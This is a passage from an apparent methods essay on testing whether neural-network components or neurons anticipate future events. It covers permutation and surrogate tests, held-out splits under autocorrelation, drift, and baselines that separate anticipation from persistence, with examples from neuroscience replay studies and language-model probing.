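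Animal experiments often have few sessions, which limits the test. With n sessions there are n! orderings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/n!, however strong the relation is. This minimum is 0.17 for three sessions, 0.04 for four and 0.008 for five.

Yuan's remedy, the permute-match test, uses more of the information in the comparisons. Suppose there are n recordings, each with an activity series and an event series. A perfect match occurs if every activity series correlates most strongly with the events from its own recording. If there is no relation, each activity series has a 1 in n chance of correlating best with its own events, and the probability that all n do so is at most 1/nⁿ. The researcher can also check the other direction, whether every event series correlates best with its own activity. If the researcher accepts a perfect match in either direction, the p-value is 2/nⁿ.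 If the researcher decides beforehand which direction to check first and finds a perfect match there, it is 1/nⁿ. Without a perfect match, the researcher uses the ordinary swapping test.

| Recordings | Smallest p-value from swapping | From a perfect match on the side checked first | From a perfect match on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
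| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.00032 | 0.00064 |

The test makes the slightly stronger assumption that the recordings are independent and follow the same distribution, whereas ordinary swapping needs only one of the two sets of series to be interchangeable. Yuan used the test on only three videos of zebrafish to confirm that the fish's swimming speed is related to how well they align with one another.

### Events drawn at random

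The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains the pseudosession method with a task in which a mouse sees stimuli on its left or right. One side is more likely for about 100 trials, and then the probabilities change. If an electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials, the neuron will appear to represent the first block. To find out how often such coincidences happen, the experimenter draws many new block sequences from the same rule and repeats the analysis with each one.

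Harris considers this the most reliable of the methods and the only one that can establish a causal effect. But it has limited use in a search for look-ahead. The experimenter does not draw the network's later moves at random, so there is no rule for drawing new ones. And if the experimenter tosses a coin at move 30, nothing in the network at move 10 can contain information about the result. The method suits events that the experimenter fixes at random at the start but that matter only later, such as the position of a goal that the network reaches after many moves.

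### Shuffling labels when testing for a sequence

Neuroscientists who study replay, the reactivation of past experiences in order, use a lag search much like the one described here. Many of them use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Suppose a person has learned that four pictures come in the order A, B, C, D. The researchers train a classifier to recognise the brain's response to each picture, then apply the four classifiers to a recording of the person at rest. This gives four time series that show how strongly the response to each picture seems to be present at each moment.

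In *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2021) test whether these series follow the learned order. At each lag Δt, they predict every series at time t + Δt from all four series at time t. The coefficients form a four-by-four table of how strongly each picture tends to follow each other picture. A second regression measures how well this table fits the transitions A to B, B to C and C to D, after allowing for each picture's tendency to follow itself. The result, one number per lag, is called sequenceness.

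If A and B are correlated and both change slowly, A's present value will correlate with B's later value even if B doesn't tend to follow A. Including B's present value in the first regression removes much of this correlation. Because the classifiers measure B with error, including all four series helps remove more of it.

To make surrogates, the researchers shuffle the names of the pictures and leave the time series unchanged. One surrogate might test the same recording for the order C, A, D, B. For each surrogate, they calculate sequenceness at every lag and keep the peak. They use the 95th percentile of these peaks as the threshold. In simulations without replay, this test kept false positives within 5%, whereas shuffling time points produced far too many. Circular shifts also failed, because replay comes in bursts.

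The permutation test assumes that the pictures are interchangeable when there is no replay. Liu, Dolan and colleagues point out that training may break this assumption. If learning the order makes the brain's response to A more similar to its response to B, the classifiers will confuse the very pictures that the hypothesis links. The researchers found no false positives from this in their simulations but could not rule them out.

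Shuffling names works only if the researcher specified the order beforehand. In the running example, renaming the components would change nothing, because the search takes the best of all 1,600 pairs whatever their names.

The number of possible orders can also be small. He, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Non-feature-specific elevated responses and feature-specific backward replay in human brain*, showed people four directions of motion in a fixed order and found the reverse order in their brain activity, most strongly at a lag of 32 milliseconds. Four directions have only 24 possible orders, so the reported p < 1/24 (about 0.042) is the strongest result this test can give.

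### Two thresholds and a test of sensitivity

Researchers who use this method don't all use the same threshold. Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2024), in *Reactivation strength during cued recall is modulated by graph distance*, report both a strict and a lenient one. The strict threshold is the highest sequenceness at any lag in any of 1,000 shuffles, and the lenient one is the 95th percentile of each shuffle's highest value. During memory recall, sequenceness reached the lenient threshold at lags of 40 to 50 milliseconds.

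The names "lenient" and "strict" are a little misleading. The lenient threshold is the ordinary 5% test, and it accounts for the search over lags. The strict threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, but it tends to rise as the researcher adds shuffles, so its meaning depends on how many were run.

In a later study, *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026) looked for replay during eight minutes of rest after people had learned associations between ten pictures. Sequenceness didn't reach either threshold at any lag. To find out whether the test could have detected replay, they took brain patterns recorded while the same people looked at the pictures and inserted them in sequence into a resting recording made before the people had seen the pictures.

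| Test data | Events per minute to reach the lenient threshold | To reach the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real resting recordings with inserted replay | about 80 | about 130 |
| Fully simulated recordings | 9 | 13 |

Kern and colleagues consider a rate of more than one event per second biologically implausible, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence about whether replay occurred. The method looked far more sensitive on fully simulated recordings, which resemble those used to validate it. These recordings lacked the brain's natural rhythms, and their patterns were much easier to tell apart than real ones.

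They also tried another surrogate, which reverses the sign of randomly chosen participants' sequenceness scores, calculates a t-statistic across participants at each lag and keeps the largest. This tests whether the effect is consistent across participants. It also needed about 80 events per minute.

A search for look-ahead can use the same check. The researcher adds a relation of known strength to real network activity, runs the whole test, and finds the weakest relation that the test usually detects. With the limit of 0.45 in the running example, the test would miss a true correlation of 0.30 in most recordings, so a negative result would not rule out substantial look-ahead.

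### Preplay and the choice of shuffle

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires mainly at certain positions. When the rat rests after running along a track, these cells often fire in the order of their positions along the track. Some researchers have reported such sequences before the rat's first visit to the track, which they call preplay, but others have found no evidence of them.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, analysed 6,749 short bursts of activity from four rats that were asleep and had not yet run on the track. Their model estimates when the activity in a burst represents movement along the track, a fixed position or a series of unrelated positions. They measured how long the represented movement lasted and compared it with three kinds of surrogate:

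| Surrogate | What it breaks | Before running | After running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the 10-millisecond slices of each burst | The order in time | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Shuffles the identities of the neurons | Which neuron prefers which position | Not significant | p < 0.001 |
| Rotates each neuron's preferred positions along the track | How the neurons' positions relate to one another | Not significant | p < 0.001 |

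The three tests have different null hypotheses. Passing the first means that the bursts are more orderly than the same slices in random order. Activity that merely changes gradually could pass it, just as autocorrelated series pass tests against shuffled time points. To pass the other two, the activity has to follow the layout of this particular track, as the claim of preplay requires.

Wu and Wei suggest that earlier studies may have disagreed because they used different shuffles. They conclude that the activity may be somewhat coordinated before the rat experiences the track, but that fewer than 1% of the bursts contain a sequence on a 100-millisecond time scale.

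In their data, the choice of surrogate also determines whether fixed positions appear rarer or more common than chance. While the rats were awake, 52.8% of the bursts represented a fixed position for more than 50 milliseconds in total. That is less than the 55.7% in bursts with shuffled time slices, but more than the 43.9% with shuffled neurons and the 44.4% with rotated positions.

### Pairing rats that never met

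One way to check a test is to run it on real data in which the effect is impossible. Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017), in *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, did this for the claim that place cells and grid cells replay the same path at the same time. They took place cells from five rats and grid cells from five other rats, paired their activity at random, and applied two published scores with various shuffles. Each combination was run 1,000 times:

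| Score | Shuffle | Runs with false coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of grid-cell activity to the path replayed by place cells | Pairs it with other replay events | 56.9% |
| | Shifts the grid cells' preferred positions | 60.5% |
| | Shifts the timing of grid-cell activity | 0% |
| Correlation between each grid cell's usual map and a map built from the replayed path | Shifts the timing of grid-cell activity | 73.6% |
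| | Shifts the grid cell's preferred positions | 33.5% |

Shifting the timing was the safest choice with the first score and the worst with the second. A shuffle's validity therefore depends on the score and the kind of data. Part of the problem was that cells from different rats had similar maps. About 21% of the pairs of place and grid cells had significantly correlated maps, probably in part because many place cells preferred the ends of the track.

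A stricter rule for selecting replay events reduced false positives for three of the four faulty combinations, but raised the highest false-positive rate from 73.6% to 85.7%. Trimper and colleagues got far fewer false positives when they used stricter tests of place-cell replay and also required a minimum amount of grid-cell activity.

Checking the false-positive rate can also mislead if the check randomises the data in the same way as the test. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, randomised the identities of neurons and counted how many events still passed a common replay test. The test required each event to beat two different shuffles at the 5% level, yet 7.5% of the randomised events from periods of running and 8.7% from later rest passed. To bring the rate down to 5%, they had to lower the significance level to about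 0.03. When they instead randomised the data in the same way as the test's own shuffle, they substantially underestimated the rate. A researcher who tests matches with circular shifts should therefore check the false-positive rate another way, such as by pairing activity from one game with events from another.

The ecological comparison of 30 tests found no method that was best in every situation. The results changed with the starting sizes of the populations, even when the interactions between species stayed the same. For scores that measure influence in one direction, the results also depended heavily on which of the two series the researcher altered. The simulations covered only two species and two kinds of competition, so the ranking of the tests may not carry over to neural networks, but there is no reason to expect the tests to behave more predictably there.

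### What a significant maximum establishes

A significant maximum rules out only the hypothesis that no component is related to any event, so at least one match exists. The researcher can also apply the same threshold to every pair in the table, because if nothing is related, the search has only a 5% chance of producing any score above the threshold.

The lag is much less certain. Suppose one component in the running example has a real relation to an event, with a correlation of 0.60 when the event comes 20 steps later. Because the event changes slowly, the component's expected correlation at lag h is 0.60 × 0.95 to the power |h − 20|, which exceeds the threshold of 0.45 at all 11 lags from 15 to 25. The test shows that the component and the event are related, but noise can easily put the peak at 17 or 23. More data would narrow this range, but the peak can still be at the wrong lag, as in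 the system described earlier whose correlation peaks at ten times the true delay.

A component can have a significant maximum at a positive lag without containing any information about the future beyond what the present provides. In the running example, a component that copied the event's current value would score above 0.45 at every lag up to 15. It would pass the test easily because the surrogates remove the relation with the present as well as the relation with the future.

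## Choosing the match on one part of the data and testing it on another

A permutation test estimates how high a score the search would reach by chance. Another approach is to search one part of the data, record the best match, and score only that match on a part the search never used.

### Learning, choosing and scoring

The full version of this method divides the data into three parts. The researcher learns the components on the first part, then runs the search on the second and chooses one component, event, sign and lag. The researcher then freezes this choice, along with any threshold or smoothing window, and computes a single score on the third part.

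The first two parts can share the same data without biasing the final score, because the third part is not used until after the freeze. The only risk of sharing is choosing a worse component, and that risk is small if the components come from activity alone. If the events influenced the training, as in Poupart's chess dictionary, some components may fit the training events too closely, and a search on the same data will favour them.

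Learning the components on the third part as well is more debatable. If the events have no relation to the activity, components learned without the events can match them only by luck, so a test of whether any relation exists remains valid. But the size of the score may still be biased. Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, studied three common ways of preparing data without looking at the outcome, such as rescaling variables or keeping those that vary most. Applying them to all the data before splitting can greatly bias the estimated accuracy in either direction. A sparse dictionary usually reconstructs its training data better than new data, so its features may also match events more cleanly in the training data than in new games.

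Using the events in the third part to make any choice defeats the purpose of the split. Examples include moving the lag from 20 to 22 because the score on those events is higher, tuning the threshold for F1 on all the data, and dropping a game because it weakens the result. Searching again after a disappointing score and testing the new match on the same events has the same effect. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is about 40%.

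Cross-validation repeats the split so that each part of the data serves once as the test. *I tried a bunch of things* (2020) shows that researchers who cross-validate every version of their analysis can still get spurious results from random data by adjusting the analysis in seemingly harmless ways. One of its recommendations is a "lock box", a portion of the data that nobody opens until the analysis is final.

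### Why random splits fail

The simplest split assigns each time step at random to one part or the other. With autocorrelated data, nearly every step in the scoring part then has neighbours in the choosing part with almost the same values. If a researcher splits the 2,000 steps of the running example into random halves, the scores of unrelated pairs in the two halves have a correlation of about 0.90, the product of the two one-step autocorrelations. The best chance match scores about 0.40 in the half used for choosing and about 0.36 in the other. The match appears to replicate because the second half is nearly a copy of the first.

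Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found this problem in influential studies that use a language model's activity to predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text. Their baseline contained no information about language. It gave similar values to moments close together in a passage and unrelated values to different passages. With random splits, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as the language model GPT2-XL, or better, in all three data sets. When they kept whole passages, sentences or stories together, the baseline necessarily scored zero. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly above the baseline's.

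The split also affected which part of GPT2-XL seemed to match the brain best. In one data set, random splits favoured the early and late layers, whereas splits that kept passages together favoured the middle ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores had correlations of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers summarised the model's activity. A random split can therefore lead a researcher to choose the wrong component as well as to overrate it. (Hadidi and colleagues themselves picked each model's best layer by its test score, so GPT2-XL's remaining score is probably a little too high.)

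How much random splits inflate accuracy depends on the data. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compares random splits with splits into consecutive blocks on 23 tasks in which a program classifies brain activity measured with near-infrared light. Using consecutive blocks lowered the average accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%, and two tasks accounted for most of the drop. If the labels change from trial to trial, neighbouring trials in the training data help little in predicting a test trial's label, just as autocorrelation inflates a correlation only if both series have it.

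### Splitting by game or leaving a gap

With games or texts, the researcher can assign whole episodes to each part. For example, the researcher could choose the match on 20 of the 40 games of 50 moves and score it on the other 20. The parts don't need a gap between them if each game starts afresh, but copies of the same level and excerpts from the same document should stay in the same part.

A single long recording needs a gap between the part used to choose the match and the part used to score it. In the running example, the autocorrelation falls below 0.01 after about 90 steps. If the researcher searches lags up to 50, the last component value in the choosing part is paired with events up to 50 steps later. The scoring part should begin 90 steps after the last of those events, so the gap has to be about 140 steps, or 7% of the recording. If the researcher drops every pair that crosses the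 end of the choosing part, a gap of 90 steps is enough.

Forecasters call this method hv-blocked cross-validation, according to *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019). It leaves a gap between the training and test blocks, which ordinary blocked cross-validation does not. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests one observation at a time and leaves out several on each side of it. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared three kinds of split in *LITcoder*, a software library for predicting brain activity from text and speech, on two data sets of people listening to stories. Scores were highest with random splits, lower with consecutive blocks, and lowest when they trimmed the edges of the blocks.

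*Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the length of the gap. It divides data from environmental sensors into seven-day blocks separated by 36 hours, the shortest lag at which the autocorrelation of the model's errors was too small to distinguish from zero. Applied directly to the running example, this rule would give a gap of about 61 steps before allowing for the lags. But a shorter recording leads to a shorter gap, because the autocorrelation is harder to distinguish from zero with less data. With 500 steps instead of 2,000, the same series would get a gap of about 47 steps. The estimated autocorrelation is also noisy, so any one recording may give a much shorter or longer gap.

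The number of cuts matters more than the exact length of the gap. If the researcher cuts the running example once in the middle and leaves no gap, an unrelated pair's scores in the two halves have a correlation of only about 0.005, because few steps are near the cut. If the researcher cuts it into 40 blocks of 50 steps, used alternately for choosing and scoring, the correlation is about 0.23, so a false match would keep nearly a quarter of its score.

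### What the split costs

Splitting the data removes the need to correct the final test for the search. If the researcher knows the lag in advance, the search covers 1,600 pairs. A match tested on all 2,000 steps then needs a correlation of about 0.41 to pass a Bonferroni correction with the right standard deviation. A single match fixed beforehand and tested on half the data needs about 0.27, or 0.28 after allowing for the gap.

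The final test still has to account for autocorrelation, because most unrelated pairs would pass the naive limit even on fresh data.

The lower limit makes splitting look more sensitive, but the match has to win the search first. In the half used for choosing, the best of the 1,600 chance correlations is typically about 0.49, and a weaker true match often loses to it. The table gives rough probabilities of detecting one true match among unrelated pairs:

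| True correlation | Wins the search in one half | Wins and passes in the other half | Is among the best ten and passes | Passes the corrected search on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7% | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.40 | 22% | 19% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |

In this example, searching all the data with a proper correction works better than splitting at every correlation strength. Most of the loss from splitting comes from choosing the wrong match, so the part used for choosing should be larger. If it has 70% of the steps, the probability of detecting a true correlation of 0.50 rises from about 50% to 68%, even though the limit on the smaller scoring part rises to 0.35.

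Freezing the ten best matches and testing all of them on the scoring half also helps. The limit rises from 0.27 to about 0.39 to correct for ten tests, but a true match no longer has to rank first to be tested. The researcher must decide how many matches to test before seeing the scoring half.

In return, the split gives an unbiased estimate of the match's strength, which is the frozen match's score on fresh data. The corrected search can show that a relation exists, but its winning score is still too high. The drop in score from the first part of the data to the second is a direct estimate of this selection bias. However, part of the bias returns if the researcher reports only matches that pass the test. For a true correlation of 0.30 and a passing limit of 0.27, the scores that pass average about 0.39.

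Researchers who study a trained network can often avoid the trade-off by having the network play more games. They can use all the existing data for the search and score the chosen match on the new games.

### Swapping the halves

In cross-fitting, the researcher chooses the match on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then repeats this with the halves swapped, so each half serves both purposes. If passing either test is enough, each should use a 2.5% level, which raises the limit from 0.27 to 0.31.

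If the search picks the same match in both halves of the data, that is itself evidence that the match is real. With 1,600 unrelated pairs at one lag, all equally likely to be picked, this would happen about once in 1,600 times. In a real network, slow components are picked more often, so both searches may pick the same one by chance.

The search may also select different matches in the two halves. The average of the two held-out scores then estimates how well the search procedure works, not how well any one component matches. A researcher who wants to report a single match can run a final search on all the data, but then no held-out data remain to score that match.

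### Neurons that fire ahead of a rat

Newman, Mashanova‐Galikova and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Vector Cells Encode a Future‐Biased Spectrum of Positions in the Rat*, used held-out data to test a lag. A boundary vector cell is a neuron that fires when a wall or edge lies at a particular distance and direction from the animal. The researchers reanalysed recordings of 35 such cells from rats looking for food in open arenas, in sessions of 10 to 16 minutes.

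They first shifted each cell's activity relative to the rat's position in steps of 20 milliseconds, up to two seconds either way, and found the shift that made the cell's firing most informative about position. The best shift was into the future for 33 of the 35 cells, with a median of 120 milliseconds. In this analysis, they chose the shift and measured the tuning on the same data, as in the study of grid cells. A more sharply tuned map also doesn't necessarily describe better when the cell fires.

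For the second analysis, the researchers divided each recording into ten consecutive segments. They used nine segments to find the shift that best predicted the cell's firing and to map its firing rate at each position. They then used this shift and map to predict the firing in the remaining segment, and repeated the procedure until every segment had served as the test. Because a shift can pair activity in one segment with a position in the next, they removed buffers around the test segment and at the ends of the recording. The buffers were the same size for every shift, so the number of time points to predict was the same for all shifts.

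The score was the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where L is the likelihood of the firing in the test segment, n is the number of time points and k is the number of fitted settings. A lower value is better. Without a shift, the BIC was 13,476. Fitting a shift lowered it by 104, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 193. The penalty for fitting one extra setting is only about 8 to 10 points, so nearly all of this change reflects how well the model predicted the firing. The improvement is real but small, at less than 1%. Averaging the rat's position over a window of time helped much more, lowering the BIC by 812 to 940 depending on the shape of the window.

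The median fitted shift was 84.5 milliseconds into the future. The shift was positive for 24 cells, within one video frame of zero for ten, and negative for one. The shifts were less uniform than in the first analysis, although the two analyses also used different scores.

Newman and colleagues measured how consistent each cell's shift was, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Consistency was 0.97 across all fits and 0.82 across separate recordings of the same cell. The second figure is more informative because any two fits to the same recording share eight of their nine segments, so they would agree even if the shift were partly noise.

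At their median speed of 15.7 cm per second, the rats move about 1.3 cm in 84.5 milliseconds. The study gives good evidence that firing best matches slightly later positions, but a rat's present position and movement largely determine where it will be 84.5 milliseconds later. The match is therefore weak evidence of look-ahead.

### Learning what hidden states mean from half a corpus

Researchers in computational linguistics have held out data to test the assignment rule itself. *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?* (Johnson, 2007) trained hidden Markov models on a newspaper corpus without labels showing which words were nouns, verbs or other parts of speech. Johnson then assigned each hidden state the part of speech it occurred with most often. With 50 states, this many-to-one rule labelled 62% of the words correctly, compared with 40% when each part of speech could have only one state.

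As described earlier, a model that gave every occurrence of a word its own state would score 100% under the many-to-one rule. Johnson suggested learning the mapping on one part of the corpus and testing it on another, but did not try it. Gao and Johnson (2008) tried it the following year in *A comparison of Bayesian estimators for unsupervised Hidden Markov Model POS taggers*. They used half of the corpus to learn which part of speech each state stood for, then used that mapping to label the other half. Giving every occurrence its own state would no longer help, because the states in the second half would never have appeared in the first.

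The same kind of model with 50 states had a held-out accuracy of 62.1% on the full corpus, practically the same as Johnson's earlier figure, so choosing the mapping on the test data had inflated the earlier score very little. That makes sense for a corpus of about a million words, where each state occurs with thousands of labelled words and its most common part of speech is rarely due to chance. In the earlier example of 50 random clusters with two points each, the many-to-one rule scored 75% on the data used to learn it but would score 50% on fresh data.

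On 24,000 words, the held-out accuracy of the 50-state model fell to 28.6%. Most of this drop probably reflects worse states rather than a worse mapping, because the one-to-one accuracy, which Gao and Johnson computed without holding out data, also fell, from 40.5% to 18.6%. A held-out score can show that the components and their labels work poorly on other data, but not which of the two is the cause.

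### Drift that crosses the split

A spurious match can still pass a test on held-out data. If a component and an unrelated event both rise slowly throughout a recording, their correlation is positive in both halves. In another recording, the component might rise while the event falls, which would make the correlation negative in both halves. The match appears to replicate within each recording, even though the correlation has opposite signs in the two recordings.

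A gap can't solve this because the drift continues across it. If both series in the running example had a one-step autocorrelation of 0.999, the autocorrelation would take about 4,600 steps to fall below 0.01, more than twice the length of the recording.

This is why cross-validation failed in Harris's comparison. Unrelated neurons seemed to predict behaviour in 100% of simulations when the test trials were chosen at random. With consecutive blocks of test trials, the rate was still 54% or 92%, depending on the behavioural variable. Predicting only later trials from earlier ones reduced these two rates to 1% and 61%. Harris considers two series truly correlated only if the relation holds across repeated recordings, so agreement between parts of one recording isn't enough.

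Drift can also hide a real relation. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from many brain regions, tried splitting the trials in chronological order, with the validation trials between the training and test trials. Performance dropped sharply from validation to test in nearly all sessions because the recordings had changed. A researcher who saw only the test score might reject a match that was real for much of the session.

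Comparisons between nearby lags are less vulnerable to slow drift. Something that drifts over minutes barely changes in 84.5 milliseconds, so drift would hardly favour one of Newman and colleagues' shifts over another. Drift could create a false relation between a cell and the rat's position, but it is unlikely to make that relation strongest for positions slightly in the future.

### New games and new networks

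Slow electrode movement is one cause of drift in brain recordings, according to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. A trained network with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, but its activity still changes as a game progresses or a text changes subject. New episodes provide a stronger test than a later part of the same episode, because drift that takes a random direction in each episode will not repeat.

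*Neuroprobe* (2025) is a benchmark for models, built from recordings by electrodes in the brains of people watching films. Its easiest test uses a different segment of the same film. A harder one uses another film watched by the same person, which rules out leakage through autocorrelation, and the hardest uses different people.

Testing on new games doesn't rule out that the match comes from a trend common to all games, such as boxes reaching their goals late. To check for this, the researcher can also run the whole-game swapping test on the new games with the frozen match.

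Testing the match on independently trained networks is an even stronger test, because it shows whether the result depends on chance in one training run. Chance can matter a lot. When Johnson trained the same model on the same corpus from ten random starting points, the one-to-one accuracy ranged from 38% to 45%. A later section describes a test on independently trained Sokoban networks.

Component numbers are arbitrary, so the researcher has to learn the new network's components and again find the one that matches the event. The match may have the opposite sign if the components can take both positive and negative values. The event, the lag, the score and the rule for choosing the component should stay the same as in the first network. If the researcher also changes the lag, the second result supports only the weaker claim that some component matches the event at some lag.

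Finding the component again is another search, so it needs its own correction or split, but with the event and lag fixed, the search covers only 200 components instead of 80,000 scores. With 2,000 new steps and the autocorrelation of the running example, a Bonferroni correction would put the limit at about 0.36, compared with 0.49 for the original search. If three independently trained networks each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, all three would pass with probability one in 8,000, provided each network had separate games. An accidental pattern in a shared set of games could produce the same false match in all three.

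## Separating anticipation from persistence

A match between a component and a later event can pass a permutation test, hold up on new games and recur in newly trained networks without showing that the network looks ahead. These checks show that the component and the event are related, but not why. Often they are related because the future resembles the present.

Suppose a component in the running example correlates at 0.8 with an event at the same moment, and the rest of its activity is noise that has nothing to do with the event at any time. The event's autocorrelation is 0.95 per step, so the component's correlation with the event h steps later is

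0.8 × 0.95ʰ.

The component's correlation with the event's future value is 0.48 at ten steps and 0.06 at fifty. The value at ten steps is above the permutation limit of 0.45 for the whole search, and it would be about the same on fresh data because the component is truly correlated with the event's present value. But the correlation with the future comes entirely from the event's persistence, so the component adds no information about the future for anyone who already knows the present value.

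### Scoring what the component adds

To separate look-ahead from persistence, a researcher first predicts the future event from present and past observations, then measures how much the component improves the prediction. For graded series, a simple measure is the partial correlation. If the component's correlation is a with the future event and b with the present event, and the present and future events correlate at c, the partial correlation is

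(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)].

In the worked case, the numerator is zero at every lag because the component's correlation with the future equals the product of the other two correlations. At lag 10, for example, the numerator is 0.479 − 0.8 × 0.599, which is zero.

For clusters and yes-or-no events, the equivalent is conditional mutual information,

I(X; F | P) = H(F | P) − H(F | P, X),

where X is the component, F the future event and P the present and past observations. H(F | P) is the uncertainty about F that remains once P is known. The result is again zero in the worked case, but an estimate from counts has an even larger upward bias than ordinary mutual information. If P has 20 possible values, the bias is about 20 times as large. For the earlier example of 12 clusters, four moves and 1,600 pairs, it would rise from 0.015 bits to about 0.3.

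A third option is to fit one model to the observations alone and another to the observations plus the component, then compare the likelihood each assigns to held-out events. In the worked case, the second model would do no better on average, and would usually do slightly worse because it has an extra parameter to fit.

The researcher should use one of these incremental scores to search for components, not only to check the one selected. Suppose a second component is unrelated to the present event but correlates at 0.5 with the part of the event ten steps later that the present event doesn't explain. Its ordinary correlation with the later event is 0.40, so a search by ordinary correlation would rank it below the component from the worked case, at 0.48. A search by partial correlation would rank it higher, because its partial correlation is 0.5 and the other component's is zero.

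Subtracting separate scores doesn't solve the problem. The present event correlates at 0.60 with the event ten steps later, so subtracting that from the second component's 0.40 gives the component a score of −0.20. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out this flaw in a common way of evaluating probes. They instead train one probe on the baseline and the network's activity together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activity, then use the difference between the two as the score. They tried this on ELMo, a language model with two layers that use context, taking the word's identity as the baseline. With separate scores, the layers contained 0.20 and 0.16 bits about a word's part of speech beyond the baseline. With the joint method they contained 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent difference between the layers.

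Persistence can also exaggerate how far ahead a component predicts, even when the component does contain information about the future. Suppose a component contains the event's exact value five steps ahead and nothing about later steps. Even with the present event in the baseline, the component's partial correlation with the event 20 steps ahead is 0.31, because the event's values at steps 5 and 20 are correlated. To claim a horizon of 20 steps, the researcher also has to include the event's values at steps 1 to 19 in the baseline.

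### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

The partial correlation is zero in the worked case only because the baseline contains the event's exact present value. If the baseline instead contained a noisy measurement of that value, with independent noise and the same 0.8 correlation with the event as the component, the component would improve the prediction because two noisy measurements are better than one. Its partial correlation at lag 10 would be 0.26, even though it does not anticipate the event.

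Leaving the past out of the baseline can have the same effect. If the agent is pushing a box steadily towards its goal, the box's next position depends on where it is now and whether it has just moved. A component that recorded only the last move would improve on a baseline that contained only the present board.

Neuroscientists studying language have run into this problem. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues recorded brain activity while people listened to a story. They represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and found that a word's embedding predicted brain activity from up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. This looked like direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words.

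Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, repeated the analysis on the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything. The coming word's embedding predicted that sound too, and predicted it better when the word was easy to guess. Neighbouring words are related, so a word's embedding carries information about the sounds that came before it. The researchers then removed from each embedding everything that the previous word's embedding could predict linearly. After this correction, the embeddings no longer predicted one another, but they still predicted the earlier sound, because a corrected embedding still identifies its word and the regression can relearn which sounds usually come before that word. Schönmann and colleagues suggest using the predictability of the stimulus as a benchmark that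 brain activity would have to exceed before it counted as evidence of prediction.

A baseline can also be too strong. A Sokoban level is fully visible and follows fixed rules, and a network without internal randomness calculates all its activity, including any plan, from the boards it has received. If P contains all of those boards, the conditional mutual information is exactly zero for every component, even in a network that searches 20 moves ahead. A baseline predictor with enough computing power would work out the same plan from the board, so adding the component would not improve its predictions.

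Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but only the readable version is of much use. Their solution is to limit the predictors to a stated family V, such as linear classifiers, and to measure

H_V(F | P) − H_V(F | P, X),

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error, measured as the negative log of the probability given to the true answer, that any predictor in V achieves. The component then gets credit for work that predictors in V can't do themselves. A claim of look-ahead therefore depends on V. If V contains only linear classifiers, a component can score well by working out something fairly simple, such as whether a wall and a box together block a corridor. A sensible precaution is to try several baselines of increasing power and report where the component stops adding anything.

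### What different baselines remove

| Baseline | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Event frequency alone | Success from guessing common events | All persistence |
| A predictor from raw observations | Persistence, as far as the predictor can use it | Any calculation too hard for the predictor, whether or not it is a plan |
| An untrained network of the same shape | Whatever the wiring provides without learning | Anything learned, including better tracking of the present |
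| The same search at negative lags | Relations that are equally strong in both directions | Other differences between past and future |

An untrained network is a useful comparison because its random weights still mix information from neighbouring squares, and a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) also keeps traces of earlier boards. A linear probe may extract more from this mixture than from the raw board. The researcher has to feed the untrained network boards from the trained network's games, because the future events would be different if the untrained network played its own.

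At negative lags, the event comes before the component's activity. The curve in the worked case is symmetric, so the component correlates at 0.48 with the event both ten steps earlier and ten steps later. If a search over lags −1 to −50 finds matches as good as those at lags 1 to 50, the matches at positive lags are poor evidence of look-ahead.

A lopsided curve is harder to interpret. A network with a good memory may match the past better than the future even if it also plans. Conversely, a component that is active when the agent walks towards a box will match the push that follows better than earlier pushes, but it may represent only the agent's position.

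*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2024) compared past and future words in this way. Adding the previous word's embedding to the current word's improved the prediction of brain activity even after the current word had begun, but adding the next word's embedding helped only once people had heard that next word. The brain activity therefore showed clear traces of past words but no sign of future ones. The study also reproduced the early signal that Goldstein and colleagues had reported, which remained after the influence of the eight preceding words was removed from each embedding. But Schönmann and colleagues' result with speech sounds shows that a signal can remain after this kind of correction without any prediction. Azizpour and colleagues also found that a model fitted to activity 300 milliseconds after a word began worked for at most about 400 milliseconds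 before it, so most of the early signal did not resemble the brain's response to the word itself.

### Probes in a Sokoban-playing network

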